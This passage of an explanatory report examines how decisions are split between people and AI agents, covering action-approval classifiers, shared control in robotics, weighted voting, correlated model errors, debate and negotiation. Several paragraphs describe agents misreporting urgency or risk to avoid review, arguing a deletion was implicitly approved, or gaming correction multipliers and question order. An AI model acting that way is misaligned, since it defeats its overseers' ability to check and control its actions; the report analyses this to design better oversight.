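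Suppose agents attempt 1,000 actions a day, five of them dangerous. At those rates, the classifier would block about four harmless actions and four dangerous ones. If the company sent her only the blocked actions, she would read eight requests, and one dangerous action would get through. If she had to approve all 1,000 and did as well as the paid testers, she would stop fewer than one of the five.

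The result depends on how hard the cases are. Ji and colleagues deliberately tested requests that left it unclear which items the agent could change, and the mode missed about four-fifths of the unsafe actions, partly because of the unreviewed tier. They warn against comparing this figure directly with the 17 per cent because their tasks were designed to be ambiguous. In the example, a filter with that miss rate would let four dangerous actions through while the engineer saw a short, reassuring queue. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

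Better information may help more than stricter filtering. Wu and colleagues built a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, reports what changed to a separate model, and keeps the result only if that model approves. Without any approval, 19.7 per cent of tasks on their main test ended in harm. With five systems that judged the text of requests and commands, the figure was between 14.8 and 18.8 per cent, and with theirs it was 6.7 per cent. (One of the five was Claude Code's automatic mode, which they ran with a different company's model as the classifier.)

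In a second test, each dangerous task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. Their system stopped the harmful command in 84 per cent of the dangerous tasks and wrongly blocked 1 per cent of the twins. When the same model judged without seeing the effects, it blocked 62 per cent of the twins. The method cannot reverse effects that leave the isolated copy, such as a payment or a message, so those still need a decision beforehand.

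### Who scores importance

Every rule here needs a score for stakes, urgency or risk. The requesting agent often has the most information about all three, but it may also benefit from a wrong score. An agent rewarded for finishing tasks does better if it overstates how urgent its request is, which moves the request up the queue, or understates the risk, which avoids a review. Training that rewards finished work could produce either habit without any intent to deceive.

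Anthropic hides the agent's own explanations from the classifier, which receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Otherwise the agent could argue that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. Adding the explanations and the results of earlier steps made the classifier worse on Anthropic's tests. But the restriction also removes useful facts, such as whether the agent looked up or invented the number of a job it cancelled.

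Wu and colleagues also found less harm with an outside judge. One system showed the agent what its command had changed and left it to undo any damage. The agent reversed changes in 66 of 102 dangerous runs, and 35 per cent of all the runs ended in harm. When a separate model judged the effects before they became permanent, 8 per cent ended in harm. The systems also differed in when the effects were judged, so the judge's independence may explain only part of the gap.

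Where possible, the company should score requests using records that the requesting agent cannot alter. A customer database can show how many people use a feature, and a backup log can show whether anyone could restore a file. To check claims about the cost of delay, the company can compare the agent's past claims with the actual costs. If the coding agent's claims average 10 a minute and the real cost averages 4, the company can multiply its future claims by 0.4. This corrects a steady bias, but an agent that learned about the multiplier could claim 25 to be treated as 10. Payments can give such an agent a reason to report honestly.

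Even scorers with nothing to gain disagree. Turan had a language model label 125 actions while playing three roles with different attitudes to risk. In the cautious role it labeled 45 of them safe, and in the pragmatic role 87. Real people might agree more or less than these simulated reviewers, but the company will still have to choose how cautious to be, because a classifier cannot determine that.

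The engineer has an interest too. If she is responsible for meeting tonight's deadline, she may be inclined to put the release in a lower tier so that it needs less review. The company can reduce that temptation by having someone who is not responsible for the deadline set the tiers before work begins.

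## Blending commands from a person and a machine

The rules so far give each decision to one agent at a time. When a driver and a lane-keeping system both turn the same steering wheel, the car can instead follow a mixture of their commands:

Executed command = α × person's command + (1 − α) × machine's command

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. If the driver steers 10 degrees left, the machine steers 2 degrees left and α is 0.75, the car steers 8 degrees left. When α is 1 the person has full control, and when it is 0 the machine does. Switching control from one to the other is therefore a special case of blending, as *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) points out. (Some researchers attach α to the machine's command, so 0.9 in one paper can mean the same as 0.1 in another.)

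### A constant weight

The simplest choice is to fix α in advance. Pappas, Chiou and colleagues (2020), in *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots*, set it at 0.5, which gave the operator's commands and those of an obstacle-avoidance program equal weight. Three expert operators drove a simulated robot through a disaster site, with a one-second delay on their commands and slow video. Each made four runs alone and four with the program. With blending, the average run took 158 seconds instead of 205, and collisions fell from 2.8 per run to 0.25. Three operators are too few to show how other people would do.

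A fixed weight for the operator's commands may work in one layout and fail in another. Maeda (2022), in *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation*, simulated a robot repeating a recorded path that an obstacle now blocked. A simulated operator steered away whenever the obstacle came close. With the obstacle in one position, the operator's commands needed a weight of at least 0.9 to prevent a collision, and in another position 0.4 was enough. Fixing the weight at 0.4 would therefore cause a crash in the first layout, while fixing it at 0.9 would leave the operator with little help from the machine in the second.

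A constant weight also gives people a reason to exaggerate their commands. If α is 0.5 and the machine is steering straight ahead, a driver who wants to turn 10 degrees has to steer 20, and the car will turn the full 20 degrees if the machine then switches itself off.

### Confidence in the person's goal

Dragan and Srinivasa proposed in 2013 that the machine's weight should depend on how confident it is about what the person is trying to do. Suppose somebody is guiding a robot arm towards either a cup or a plate. The program compares the movement so far with an efficient movement to each object, and the less efficient the movement would be for an object, the less likely that object is to be the goal:

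Probability of a goal ∝ e^(−wasted effort if that were the goal)

If the wasted effort is 0.5 for the cup and 2.5 for the plate, the cup has a probability of 88 per cent. The designer then chooses a curve that turns this probability into the machine's weight. For example, the weight might stay at 0 up to 50 per cent and then rise steadily to 0.8 at 100 per cent. Here, the machine's weight would be about 0.6 and α about 0.4.

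The person usually gets closer to the goal as the program becomes more confident, so the machine tends to take over towards the end. That is a mistake if it knows which object she wants but not exactly where the object is. Li, Bowman and Zhang (2020), in *A General Arbitration Model for Robust Human-Robot Shared Control*, therefore multiply two kinds of confidence:

Machine's weight = confidence about which target × confidence about reaching it

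With some made-up values, the product gives a bell-shaped curve:

| Distance from target | Which target | Reaching it | Machine's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Halfway | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Near | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The person chooses the target, the machine does much of the travelling, and the person makes the final adjustments.

Li and colleagues compared this curve with two others, one on which the machine's weight rises all the way to the target and one on which it falls all the way. Ten participants made a total of 370 approaches, using a joystick to guide a robot arm holding a screwdriver towards bolts. The experimenters deliberately made the machine head for the wrong bolt for the first 5 or 10 seconds, and misplaced every bolt by 1 or 3 centimetres.

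The rising curve did worst. Its success rate was as low as 37 per cent in two of the four conditions, because the machine had most of the control when the arm reached the place where the machine had wrongly located the bolt. The falling curve succeeded almost as often as the bell-shaped one (about 6 percentage points less on average) but took significantly longer. Participants also rated the bell-shaped curve highest.

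Li and colleagues designed their curve for the same two kinds of error that they then introduced in their simulations. When the machine knew the bolts' true positions, all three curves succeeded every time unless the machine pursued the wrong bolt for a very long time. With small errors of both kinds, the falling curve was the fastest. A designer should therefore find out which mistakes the machine makes before choosing a curve.

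### Agreement between the two commands

The weight can also depend on how similar the two commands are. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The machine gets more weight when the cosine is high.

*SAPS* (2026) compared this rule with a constant α of 0.5, with taking over from the machine completely, and with unassisted control. The machine was a pretrained robot-control model. In simulation, the similarity rule lowered users' reported workload by about 18 points on a 100-point scale compared with unassisted control. The constant weight did not lower it, probably because one task required the user to keep moving directly against the model, and equal and opposite commands cancel out when weighted equally. On a physical robot, all three forms of sharing reduced workload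 by 13 to 18 points.

If similarity guides the blending, the machine has the least influence when it and the person disagree, including every time the person makes a mistake that the machine could correct.

Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, combine similarity with two other signals. One is how closely the present situation resembles the machine's training data, which serves as a measure of its confidence. The other is how hard the person is pushing the controls. The machine's weight is the product of two terms:

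Machine's weight = f(similarity − push) × f(confidence − push), where f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(x − 0.5)))

Suppose the commands agree perfectly and the machine's confidence is 0.9. If the person pushes at 20% of full strength, the machine's weight is 0.84, but at 60% it falls to 0.03. She can take back control by pushing harder, without finding a switch. The program averages each new weight with the previous one so that control doesn't shift abruptly.

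The purpose of BlenDAgger is to train robots. A person corrects a robot's mistakes, and the robot learns from the corrections. In the standard method, she has full control during a correction, whereas BlenDAgger blends her commands with the robot's. After five rounds of corrections by two experts, the robots did the tasks alone:

| Task | Success after blended corrections | Success after full-control corrections |
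|---|---|---|
| Scooping almonds (real robot) | 50% | 15% |
| Putting a can in a cupboard (real robot) | 70% | 40% |
| Preparing coffee (simulated) | 27% | 19% |
| Thawing food in a microwave (simulated) | 12% | 5% |
| Moving an object to a cabinet (simulated) | about 90% | about 90% |

The figures for the real robots come from 20 attempts each, and the two experts were among the paper's authors. Fourteen novices then made corrections on one of the two real tasks, using both methods. With blending, they finished faster, and robots trained on their corrections did better in three of four comparisons. The novices noticed little difference between the methods, and they did not rate blending as smoother even though it made the changes of control measurably smoother.

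It is unclear how much the elaborate formula contributes. In the coffee task, after three rounds, the robot succeeded 27 per cent of the time with the formula, 15 per cent with a constant weight of 0.5 and 5 per cent with full-control corrections, so blending at a constant weight already helped. The formula more clearly reduced the time the person took to regain control, typically from 1.15 seconds to 0.2.

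### How two safe commands cause a crash

Suppose an obstacle is straight ahead, and a vehicle has to steer at least 20 degrees to either side to miss it. The person steers 30 degrees left and the machine steers 30 degrees right. Either command alone is safe, but blending them with equal weights sends the vehicle straight into the obstacle. The vehicle misses it only if α, the weight on the person's command, is at least 5/6 or at most 1/6.

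*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) shows why the problem is hard to fix by choosing α, the weight that sets how much the person's and the machine's commands each count. If the person's weight is high enough to be safe, the machine gives almost no help, but if the machine's weight is high enough, the machine overrides a choice that was already safe.

He also proves when averaging is the right thing to do. In his model, each side has a range of paths it considers plausible. If each range has a single peak, a weighted average gives the best balance of safety, efficiency and agreement with the person. The best weight is then:

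α = V / (V + G)

V is the machine's uncertainty about its own best path, and G is how far the machine may depart from the person's path. If V is 3 and G is 1, α is 0.75. But if either range has two peaks, such as one on each side of an obstacle, the average generally isn't the best answer and may lie in the gap between them. Trautman did no experiments. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) later searched automatically for situations in which shared control fails. The search found collisions even when the simulated person steered almost perfectly, because the two inputs pointed to opposite sides of the obstacle.

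Linear blending nevertheless remains one of the most widely used methods, according to *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026). It is simple to build, and the problem may never arise in open space.

### Learning when to leave the choice to the person

One remedy is to keep blending but give the person control where the paths divide. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice, 2021) does this for a robot arm reaching for one of several objects. The program has a sub-policy for each object, which gives the best direction to move if that object is the goal. The program represents each direction as a peak on a circle and adds the peaks. The sum has a single peak when the sub-policies agree or one goal is far more likely than the others, and several peaks when the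 arm could reasonably go more than one way.

The program then learns by trial and error how to combine the commands. Where there are several peaks, it loses points for departing from the person's command. Where there is one, it loses points for departing from the machine's command for the object the person turned out to want. It also loses 10 points for hitting the obstacle and gains 10 for reaching the object. After training, it mostly followed the person as the arm approached the obstacle, the machine while the arm went around it, the person again while she chose between objects, and the machine for the final grasp.

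Oh and colleagues tested it with simulated users, making 15 attempts with each:

| Simulated user | With the disagreement rule | Trained without that rule | No assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers straight at the object | 13 successes, 2 collisions | 10 successes, 9 collisions | 11 successes, 7 collisions |
| Misjudges where the object is | 8 successes, 0 collisions | 6 successes, 1 collision | 3 successes, 0 collisions |
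| Somewhat erratic | 14 successes, 0 collisions | 12 successes, 2 collisions | 14 successes, 1 collision |

(An attempt could count as both a success and a collision, because the simulated arm could pass through the obstacle.)

The rule helped most when the user ignored the obstacle. It made little difference to the somewhat erratic user, who succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts alone. No real people took part, and a real person might steer differently once she notices that the machine follows her only some of the time.

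The near-target stage also shows how much these methods depend on the machine's information. Li and colleagues return control to the person close to the target because the machine may have misplaced it, whereas Oh and colleagues' program gives the machine control there because one goal has become far more likely than the others. A machine that had identified the right object but had the wrong position for it could take control and still miss.

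### Changing only unsafe commands

Minimum intervention abandons the average altogether. The machine leaves the person's command alone if it is safe, and otherwise makes the smallest change that would make it safe:

Executed command = the safe command closest to the person's

In the obstacle example, if the person steers 30 degrees left, the vehicle does too. If she steers only 5 degrees left, the machine increases the angle to 20. The machine is not biased towards the right-hand side, which could pull her back towards the obstacle. Runtime assurance, by comparison, hands control to a backup controller, which may do something quite different from what the person was attempting.

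*Variable-Scaling Rate Control for Collision-Free Teleoperation of an Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* (2019) describes two ways to blend commands. The first moves the robot to the closest state that meets the safety criteria. The second replaces any sufficiently poor command from the person, even a safe one, with the closest command that is nearly as good as the best. This gives the person more help but less control than the first.

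The closest safe command can change abruptly when there is an obstacle ahead. If the person steers 1 degree left, the machine steers 20 degrees left, but if her hand then slips to 1 degree right, the machine steers 20 degrees right. To prevent this, a designer could make the machine keep to one side until the vehicle has passed the obstacle.

A harder problem is deciding what counts as safe. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) gives two examples of a self-driving car that blends the driver's commands with its own and has a guard that blocks unsafe ones. In the first, a driver looks up from her phone, wrongly thinks the car is about to crash, and jerks the wheel towards oncoming traffic. The guard blocks her command, and the car carries on safely. In the second, the car has to merge into heavy traffic but can't find a route it classifies as safe enough. The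 same guard blocks every attempt by the driver to pull out, so the car stays where it is. Removing the guard would let her merge but would also make the first case dangerous.

### Letting the person's input shape one policy

In policy shaping, only the machine sends commands to the motors, but it takes the person's input into account when it chooses them. *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (Yousefi, Chen and Sharf, 2023) describes this as combining the person's and the machine's inputs in series, whereas blending combines them in parallel.

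Suppose the machine scores the route to the right of the obstacle at 0.55 and the route to the left at 0.45. The person steers left, which people do 90 per cent of the time when they want the left-hand route and 10 per cent of the time when they want the other. The program multiplies each score by the matching probability:

Left: 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405

Right: 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.055

The machine goes left. The path straight ahead is never an option, because the machine chooses between whole routes instead of averaging them. Trautman's own proposal similarly keeps every safe route as an option and favours those close to the person's.

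The machine can also help before it has identified the person's goal. If two cups stand close together on a table, the machine can start moving towards both while the person is still deciding. A blending system that waits until it has identified one cup with confidence would leave the person to make this initial movement alone.

Yousefi and colleagues identify two drawbacks of policy shaping. It requires heavy computation, because the machine has to evaluate many possible goals and routes while the robot is moving. People also report feeling less comfortable with it, even in cases where it performs better.

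### Speed or control

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) compares blending with a single policy that takes the person's input into account. Ten people used both methods to pick up objects with a robot arm. They were faster with the single policy and used the controls less. The researchers had predicted in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) that people would therefore prefer the single policy. The participants recognised that it was quicker, but they felt more in control with blending and had no clear overall preference. This surprised the researchers, because earlier studies had found that people were usually more satisfied when they finished sooner, even if they had less control.

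Some participants preferred the single policy, contrary to the average. One said that it took more practice to learn, so opinions might have changed after a longer session. Oh and colleagues cite this study and another, in which people with spinal cord injuries used an assistive arm, and conclude that some users prefer to keep control even when the task takes longer.

These users do not necessarily want to do everything themselves. In the physical-robot part of *SAPS*, six of 13 first-place votes went to having the robot take over outright, four to the constant weight and three to the similarity rule. Unassisted control got none. Maeda had 11 participants drive a simulated household robot with two kinds of help. In one, the robot added its movement to theirs the whole time. In the other, it suspended its movement whenever they used the controls and resumed when they stopped. The two performed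 about equally well, but only the second was significantly less tiring than driving without help. People may mind assistance less if it stops as soon as they act.

A designer who measures only speed could therefore build a system that its users dislike. How much their preference should count depends on the task. Someone who eats with a robot arm every day may reasonably accept a slower meal to control how the spoon moves. A patient, however, gains nothing from a surgeon's enjoyment of control if that control makes the operation slower or less accurate.

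### Two pilots and two side-sticks

Some airliners combine the commands of two people. On Airbus's A320 and A330 families, each pilot has a side-stick, and the sticks are not mechanically linked, so neither pilot can feel the other's inputs. According to Airbus's operating manuals, if both pilots move their sticks at once, the flight computers add the two inputs, up to the equivalent of one stick at full deflection. A voice announces "dual input" and lights flash in front of both pilots. Either pilot can press a button on the stick to take priority and cancel the other's input.

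Adding the pilots' inputs differs from taking a weighted average when the pilots agree. If both pull back halfway, an average with equal weights gives half deflection, but the sum gives full deflection, which neither pilot asked for. Opposing inputs cancel, as they do in blending, so if one pilot pulls fully back and the other pushes fully forward, the aircraft receives no command to raise or lower its nose.

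The 2012 final report by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, describes both problems on Air France flight 447, an A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009. The pilot in the left seat announced that he was taking the controls and pressed his priority button. The pilot in the right seat took priority back almost immediately, without saying so. In the last minute, both moved their sticks at the same time. The conflict was only a small part of the accident, in which ice blocked the speed sensors and the crew did not recognise that the aircraft had stalled. But it shows that the button allows the mutual preemption that Mercier and colleagues warn against, because the last pilot to press it gets priority and each can take control from the other.

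### Which decisions can be blended

Two commands can be blended safely if they are quantities of the same kind and every value between them is acceptable. If a driver commands 50 kilometres an hour and the machine commands 40, 45 is normally acceptable. Mathematicians call a set of options convex if it includes every value between any two of its members. The acceptable angles for steering around an obstacle lie in two separate ranges, one on each side, so the average of two safe commands can steer the vehicle into the obstacle.

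The same test works outside robotics. Suppose the coding agent wants to publish the release at 6 a.m., before customers start work, and the engineer wants to publish it at 8 p.m., after they finish. The midpoint is 1 p.m., when an interruption would do the most harm.

A yes-or-no choice has no middle value, so if the engineer wants to publish a release and the security agent wants to hold it back, the company can't half publish it. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* makes the same point about a robot that can move only in fixed directions, where "up" and "right" don't combine into a third command. The paper's method blends the probabilities of the commands instead, so with equal weights the robot would go up half the time and right half the time. For the release, this would amount to tossing a coin, with each side having equal influence on the odds, but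 the company would still either publish the flaw or not.

The company can sometimes compromise by choosing how many customers receive the new version first, such as a tenth. This works if the worry is a fault that the company can detect and correct before releasing the version to the rest. But if the flaw would let an attacker who gets into one customer's account read everybody's data, even a partial release would expose every customer, so the company has to choose one option or the other, perhaps by a weighted vote.

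## Combining the judgements of several agents

A company that settles a release by weighted vote must first decide how much each agent's vote counts. If it gives every agent an equal vote, it ignores that some are better judges, but if it follows only the agent most likely to be right, it wastes what the others know.

### The weight of a vote

Suppose the question is whether the release is safe, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and either mistake would do the same harm. Each agent is right with a known probability p, whichever answer is correct, and the agents make their mistakes independently. The company will then make the fewest mistakes if it adds up the weights on each side and follows the heavier one, using:

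Weight of a vote = ln(p / (1 − p))

The fraction is the odds that the agent is right. When independent agents agree, their odds multiply, and logarithms turn the multiplication into addition.

A human expert who is right 80 per cent of the time has odds of 4 and a weight of 1.386. An AI agent that is right 65 per cent of the time has odds of 1.857 and a weight of 0.619. If several such agents all disagree with the expert, the result depends on how many there are:

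| Agents against the expert | Their combined weight | Who prevails | Chance that the winning side is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.619 | Expert | 68% |
| Two | 1.238 | Expert | 54% |
| Three | 1.857 | Agents | 62% |

The weighted vote of the expert and three agents is right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for the expert alone and 72 per cent for a majority of the three agents. An agent that is right half the time has a weight of zero. One that is right 40 per cent of the time has a negative weight, so the company should count its vote for the opposite answer.

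The rule needs two adjustments for most real releases. If 90 per cent of releases are safe, the total for "safe" starts at ln 9, or 2.197, before any votes. If publishing an unsafe version does 20 times as much harm as holding back a safe one, the total must reach at least ln 20, or 2.996, to justify publishing. With no votes, the company should hold the release, but the expert's approval alone would raise the total to 3.583, which is enough to publish.

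The weights are only as reliable as the estimates of accuracy. If the company believed the expert was right 95 per cent of the time, her weight would be 2.944 and she would outvote four of the agents. Weights based on an agent's stated confidence have the same weakness. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a comparison of equal votes, votes weighted by the agents' confidence, and votes weighted by calibrated confidence. The calibrated weights did best, by a small margin.

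### When three votes are really one

If the three agents always err together, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one agent's opinion. Their combined weight is then 0.619, so the expert should prevail. A company that counted them as three independent opinions would follow them every time and be right in 65 per cent of cases, instead of the 80 per cent it would achieve by following the expert.

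A much weaker connection can change the result. Suppose the agents share a single judgement on one question in eight, perhaps because they read the same faulty notice, and judge the rest independently. The odds that their unanimous verdict is right fall from 6.4:1 to 3.96:1, just below the expert's 4:1.

Language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. On one set, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. Replacing a weak agent with a strong one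 may therefore improve a vote less than the strong agent's accuracy suggests. Shared errors also weaken review by a second model. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the others, it overrated those less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. The paper attributes the vote's poor result to shared errors. Giving each model an equal vote probably contributed, since it let weak models outvote strong ones.

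Agents can be highly confident and still share an error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models were sometimes confident in the same wrong answer, and that all four failed on six of 46 difficult science questions. The sample is too small to show how common such shared failures are.

Most of these figures concern which wrong answer two models choose when both are wrong. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so for the release the company needs to know how often the agents are wrong on the same occasions. It can find out by comparing the agents' past judgements with what happened.

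### Voting or discussion

Agents could also discuss the question before they vote. In a typical debate between language models, each agent answers alone, reads the others' answers and reasons, and answers again. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared several forms of debate with a simple majority of the first answers, using five copies of a small model and seven tests:

| Model | One agent | Majority of five | Best form of debate |
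|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

Most of the benefit came from having several answers. For Qwen, however, voting's whole lead over debate came from the arithmetic test, where voting scored 99 per cent and debate 76 per cent. The two were practically equal on average across the other six tests.

Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which an agent's belief is a set of points assigned to possible answers. Suppose an agent has three points for the correct answer and two for a wrong one, so it answers correctly 60 per cent of the time. It then hears an answer from a peer with the same beliefs and adds a point to that answer. Its chance of being correct rises to 4/6 with probability 0.6 and falls to 3/6 with probability 0.4, so the average is still 60 per cent. In this model, debate changes individual agents' beliefs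 but does not make them more accurate on average.

This assumes that a wrong answer is as persuasive as a correct one. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts it with another theory, in which debate can beat the initial vote if at least one agent starts with the answer closest to the truth and some further conditions hold. Discussion should therefore help most when agents can check a good argument, as when the security agent shows the others the notice about the faulty library.

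*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of reading other agents' answers from the effect of thinking for longer. Groups of three identical agents answered up to 2,400 questions. Either the agents debated, or each reconsidered its own answer alone for the same number of rounds. Debate was 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points more accurate than a vote on the first answers, depending on the model, and the smallest gain could be due to chance. But all three agents agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often after debate than after separate reflection.

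Batra and colleagues express the loss of independence as a number of effective voters:

Effective voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the agents in whether they answer correctly. Three agents count as three effective voters when ρ is 0 and as one when ρ is 1. On questions where the agents initially disagreed, twelve rounds of debate left 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after separate reflection. Groups that began split two to one and were in agreement after three rounds had usually adopted the majority's original answer.

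The agents also seemed to give way to their peers before doing any reasoning. Of the Qwen agents that were about to change their answers, 65 per cent already favoured their eventual answer when the experimenters stopped them before they had written any reasoning. The figure was 22 per cent when the agents had only their own earlier answer to reconsider. All three models were small, and larger ones may be less easily swayed. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) also found that extra rounds of discussion before a vote slightly reduced accuracy, though on only one set of questions.

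The company should therefore record each agent's vote before the agents see one another's answers. The agents can exchange evidence afterwards, but the company should not count their later agreement as three separate confirmations.

### Majorities that contradict each other

Some decisions depend on several judgements. Suppose the company's policy is to publish if, and only if, the code is safe and the instructions are accurate. Three agents vote:

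| | Is the code safe? | Are the instructions accurate? | Should we publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Security agent | No | Yes | No |
| Documentation agent | Yes | No | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Every agent has applied the policy correctly, but the majority accepts both conditions for publishing and rejects publication. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

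The order of the questions then decides the outcome. If the company asks about the code and then the instructions, and applies its policy to the answers, it publishes. If it asks first whether to publish, it doesn't. If it asks about the code and then about publishing, it has to conclude that the instructions are inaccurate, although two of the three agents think they are accurate. An agent that controlled the order could get the result it wanted without misreporting anything, so the company should set the order before it knows the votes.

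Which order is better depends on the mistake the company most wants to avoid. Suppose each agent is right about each condition 80 per cent of the time, independently. When both conditions hold, voting on the conditions leads to publication 80 per cent of the time, and voting on the conclusion 70 per cent. When exactly one condition fails, voting on the conditions leads to wrongful publication 9.3 per cent of the time, and voting on the conclusion 6.9 per cent. Voting on the conclusion therefore suits a company that fears a bad release much more than a delay.

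Voting separately on each condition also lets the company weight the agents differently for each one. If the security agent is right about safety 95 per cent of the time and the other two 65 per cent, it outvotes them on that question by 2.944 to 1.238. If the weights favour the documentation agent similarly on the instructions, both answers in the table become "no", which agrees with the majority against publishing. Weighting would not resolve every such conflict.

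### Disagreement as a reason to involve a person

In the first table, the expert's judgement prevails over that of two other agents, although it has only a 54 per cent chance of being right. A company may prefer to have a person review cases with such a split.

Sepúlveda-Fontaine and Amigó (2026), in *An Entropy-based Framework for Hybrid Coalitions in Game Theory. Part I*, build a rule of this kind for one person and one AI agent. It compares how often each has chosen every action in similar situations, using a measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

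D = H(average of the two patterns) − average of H(person's pattern) and H(AI agent's pattern)

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. With two actions, it is 0 for someone who always does the same thing and 1 for someone who does each half the time. D runs from 0, when the two patterns are identical, to 1, when they never overlap. The AI agent acts if D is at or below a lower threshold, and the person acts if D is at or above an upper one. Between the two thresholds, a random draw selects the person with probability D.

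The thresholds tried included 0.2 and 0.85. With those values, a choice between holding and publishing would go as follows:

| Engineer has held | AI agent has held | D | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 50% of the time | 0.15 | AI agent |
| 90% | 10% | 0.53 | Engineer, with a 53% chance |
| 99% | 1% | 0.92 | Engineer |

Sepúlveda-Fontaine and Amigó call this arrangement "human arbitration", but it gives the person less control than the name suggests, because the measure is based on past habits, not the present dispute. In the first row, the engineer and the AI agent would disagree half the time, and the AI agent would act anyway. For a release, it would be safer to compare the two current recommendations as well.

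They tested the rule in a simulated world with two situations, two actions and no human participants. Over runs of up to 50,000 steps, the habits of the simulated person and the AI agent converged until D was close to zero. This is partly because the learning rule moves the AI agent's habits towards whatever action the system has just carried out, and does the same to the person's habits whenever D is low. The simulation does not show that they converge on good decisions. Once the two agree, the AI agent makes every choice, and the system never brings in the person when both share a mistake.

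### What people do when two AI agents agree

When a person sees the AI agents' answers, whether the agents agree strongly affects her decision. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied this in two quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. On the collaborative questions, the players first agreed on their own answer, then saw two AI agents' answers, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final team answer.

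The players' first answers were right 42.8 per cent of the time, and a randomly chosen AI agent was right 59.4 per cent of the time. The final answers were right 81.7 per cent of the time, better than always picking the better of the two AI answers (77.6 per cent).

When both AI agents gave the same correct answer, teams switched to it 82 per cent of the time. When the agents disagreed, teams switched to an AI answer only 45 per cent of the time, even if one of the agents was right. Teams rarely gave up a correct answer for a wrong one (1.7 per cent of the time), but they did so more than 10 per cent of the time when both agents agreed on the wrong answer. When a team started with a wrong answer and one agent repeated it, the team failed to adopt a correct answer in 64.5 per cent of cases.

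Confidence scores did not help much when the AI agents disagreed, because the more confident agent was right only about half the time. The agents came from different builders, so a score of 90 per cent from one did not mean the same as 90 per cent from another. Experience helped more, as the teams' success in picking the correct agent when the two disagreed rose from 27 to 75 per cent over the rounds.

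Quiz questions allow many wrong answers, so two AI agents that reason independently will seldom give the same one. Agreement on a yes-or-no question, such as whether to publish, is weaker evidence that the answer is right. Several of the quiz agents also used the same underlying models, which alone could make them agree. For the release, the engineer should commit to her own view before reading the agents' votes, as the players did, and should know which agents share a model or a source.

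### Negotiating as equals

Voting suits a dispute about a fact. When a person and a machine have different goals, or each has information that is hard to explain to the other, they can negotiate. In his Karlsruhe doctoral thesis, *Human-Machine Cooperative Decision Making*, Rothfuß (2022) argues that they should sometimes negotiate with equal authority. In his example of a highly automated car, a driver who always leads may ignore a sound objection based on a message from another vehicle, while a car that always leads may ignore what the driver sees when its sensors are blocked. Equal authority applies to the choice of manoeuvre, and the driver may still switch the automation off.

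In his account, the person and the machine face a short list of options, ideally no more than about four, so that the person can keep them all in mind. Each privately assigns a value to every option and may make an offer at any time. Neither can withdraw an offer. Both are under pressure to agree, for example because a junction is approaching, which helps to prevent a deadlock.

Rothfuß develops two models of how a person and a machine make concessions to each other. In one, the adaptive negotiation model, each side has a target for how good an outcome it will accept, and lowers that target over time. The machine estimates how fast the person is conceding and adapts to that rate.

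A simplified example with fixed rates shows why the speed of concession matters. The engineer and the coding agent value three publication dates as follows:

| | Tonight | Tomorrow | Next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Engineer | 0 | 6 | 10 |

Both targets start at 10. If the agent lowers its target by 1 a minute and the engineer lowers hers by 0.5, they settle on tomorrow after eight minutes, when she accepts it and the agent already has. If she lowers hers by only 0.4 a minute, they settle on next week after nine minutes, because the agent accepts it before she would have accepted tomorrow. She gets her first choice by lowering her target more slowly, although neither the facts nor the values have changed.

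The other model extends the war of attrition, a game in which waiting hurts both sides and the one that holds out longer wins. Each side knows how much it would lose by giving way but knows only the probabilities of the other's possible losses. It therefore chooses how long to hold out before moving to another option, and this process can take several stages when there are several options.

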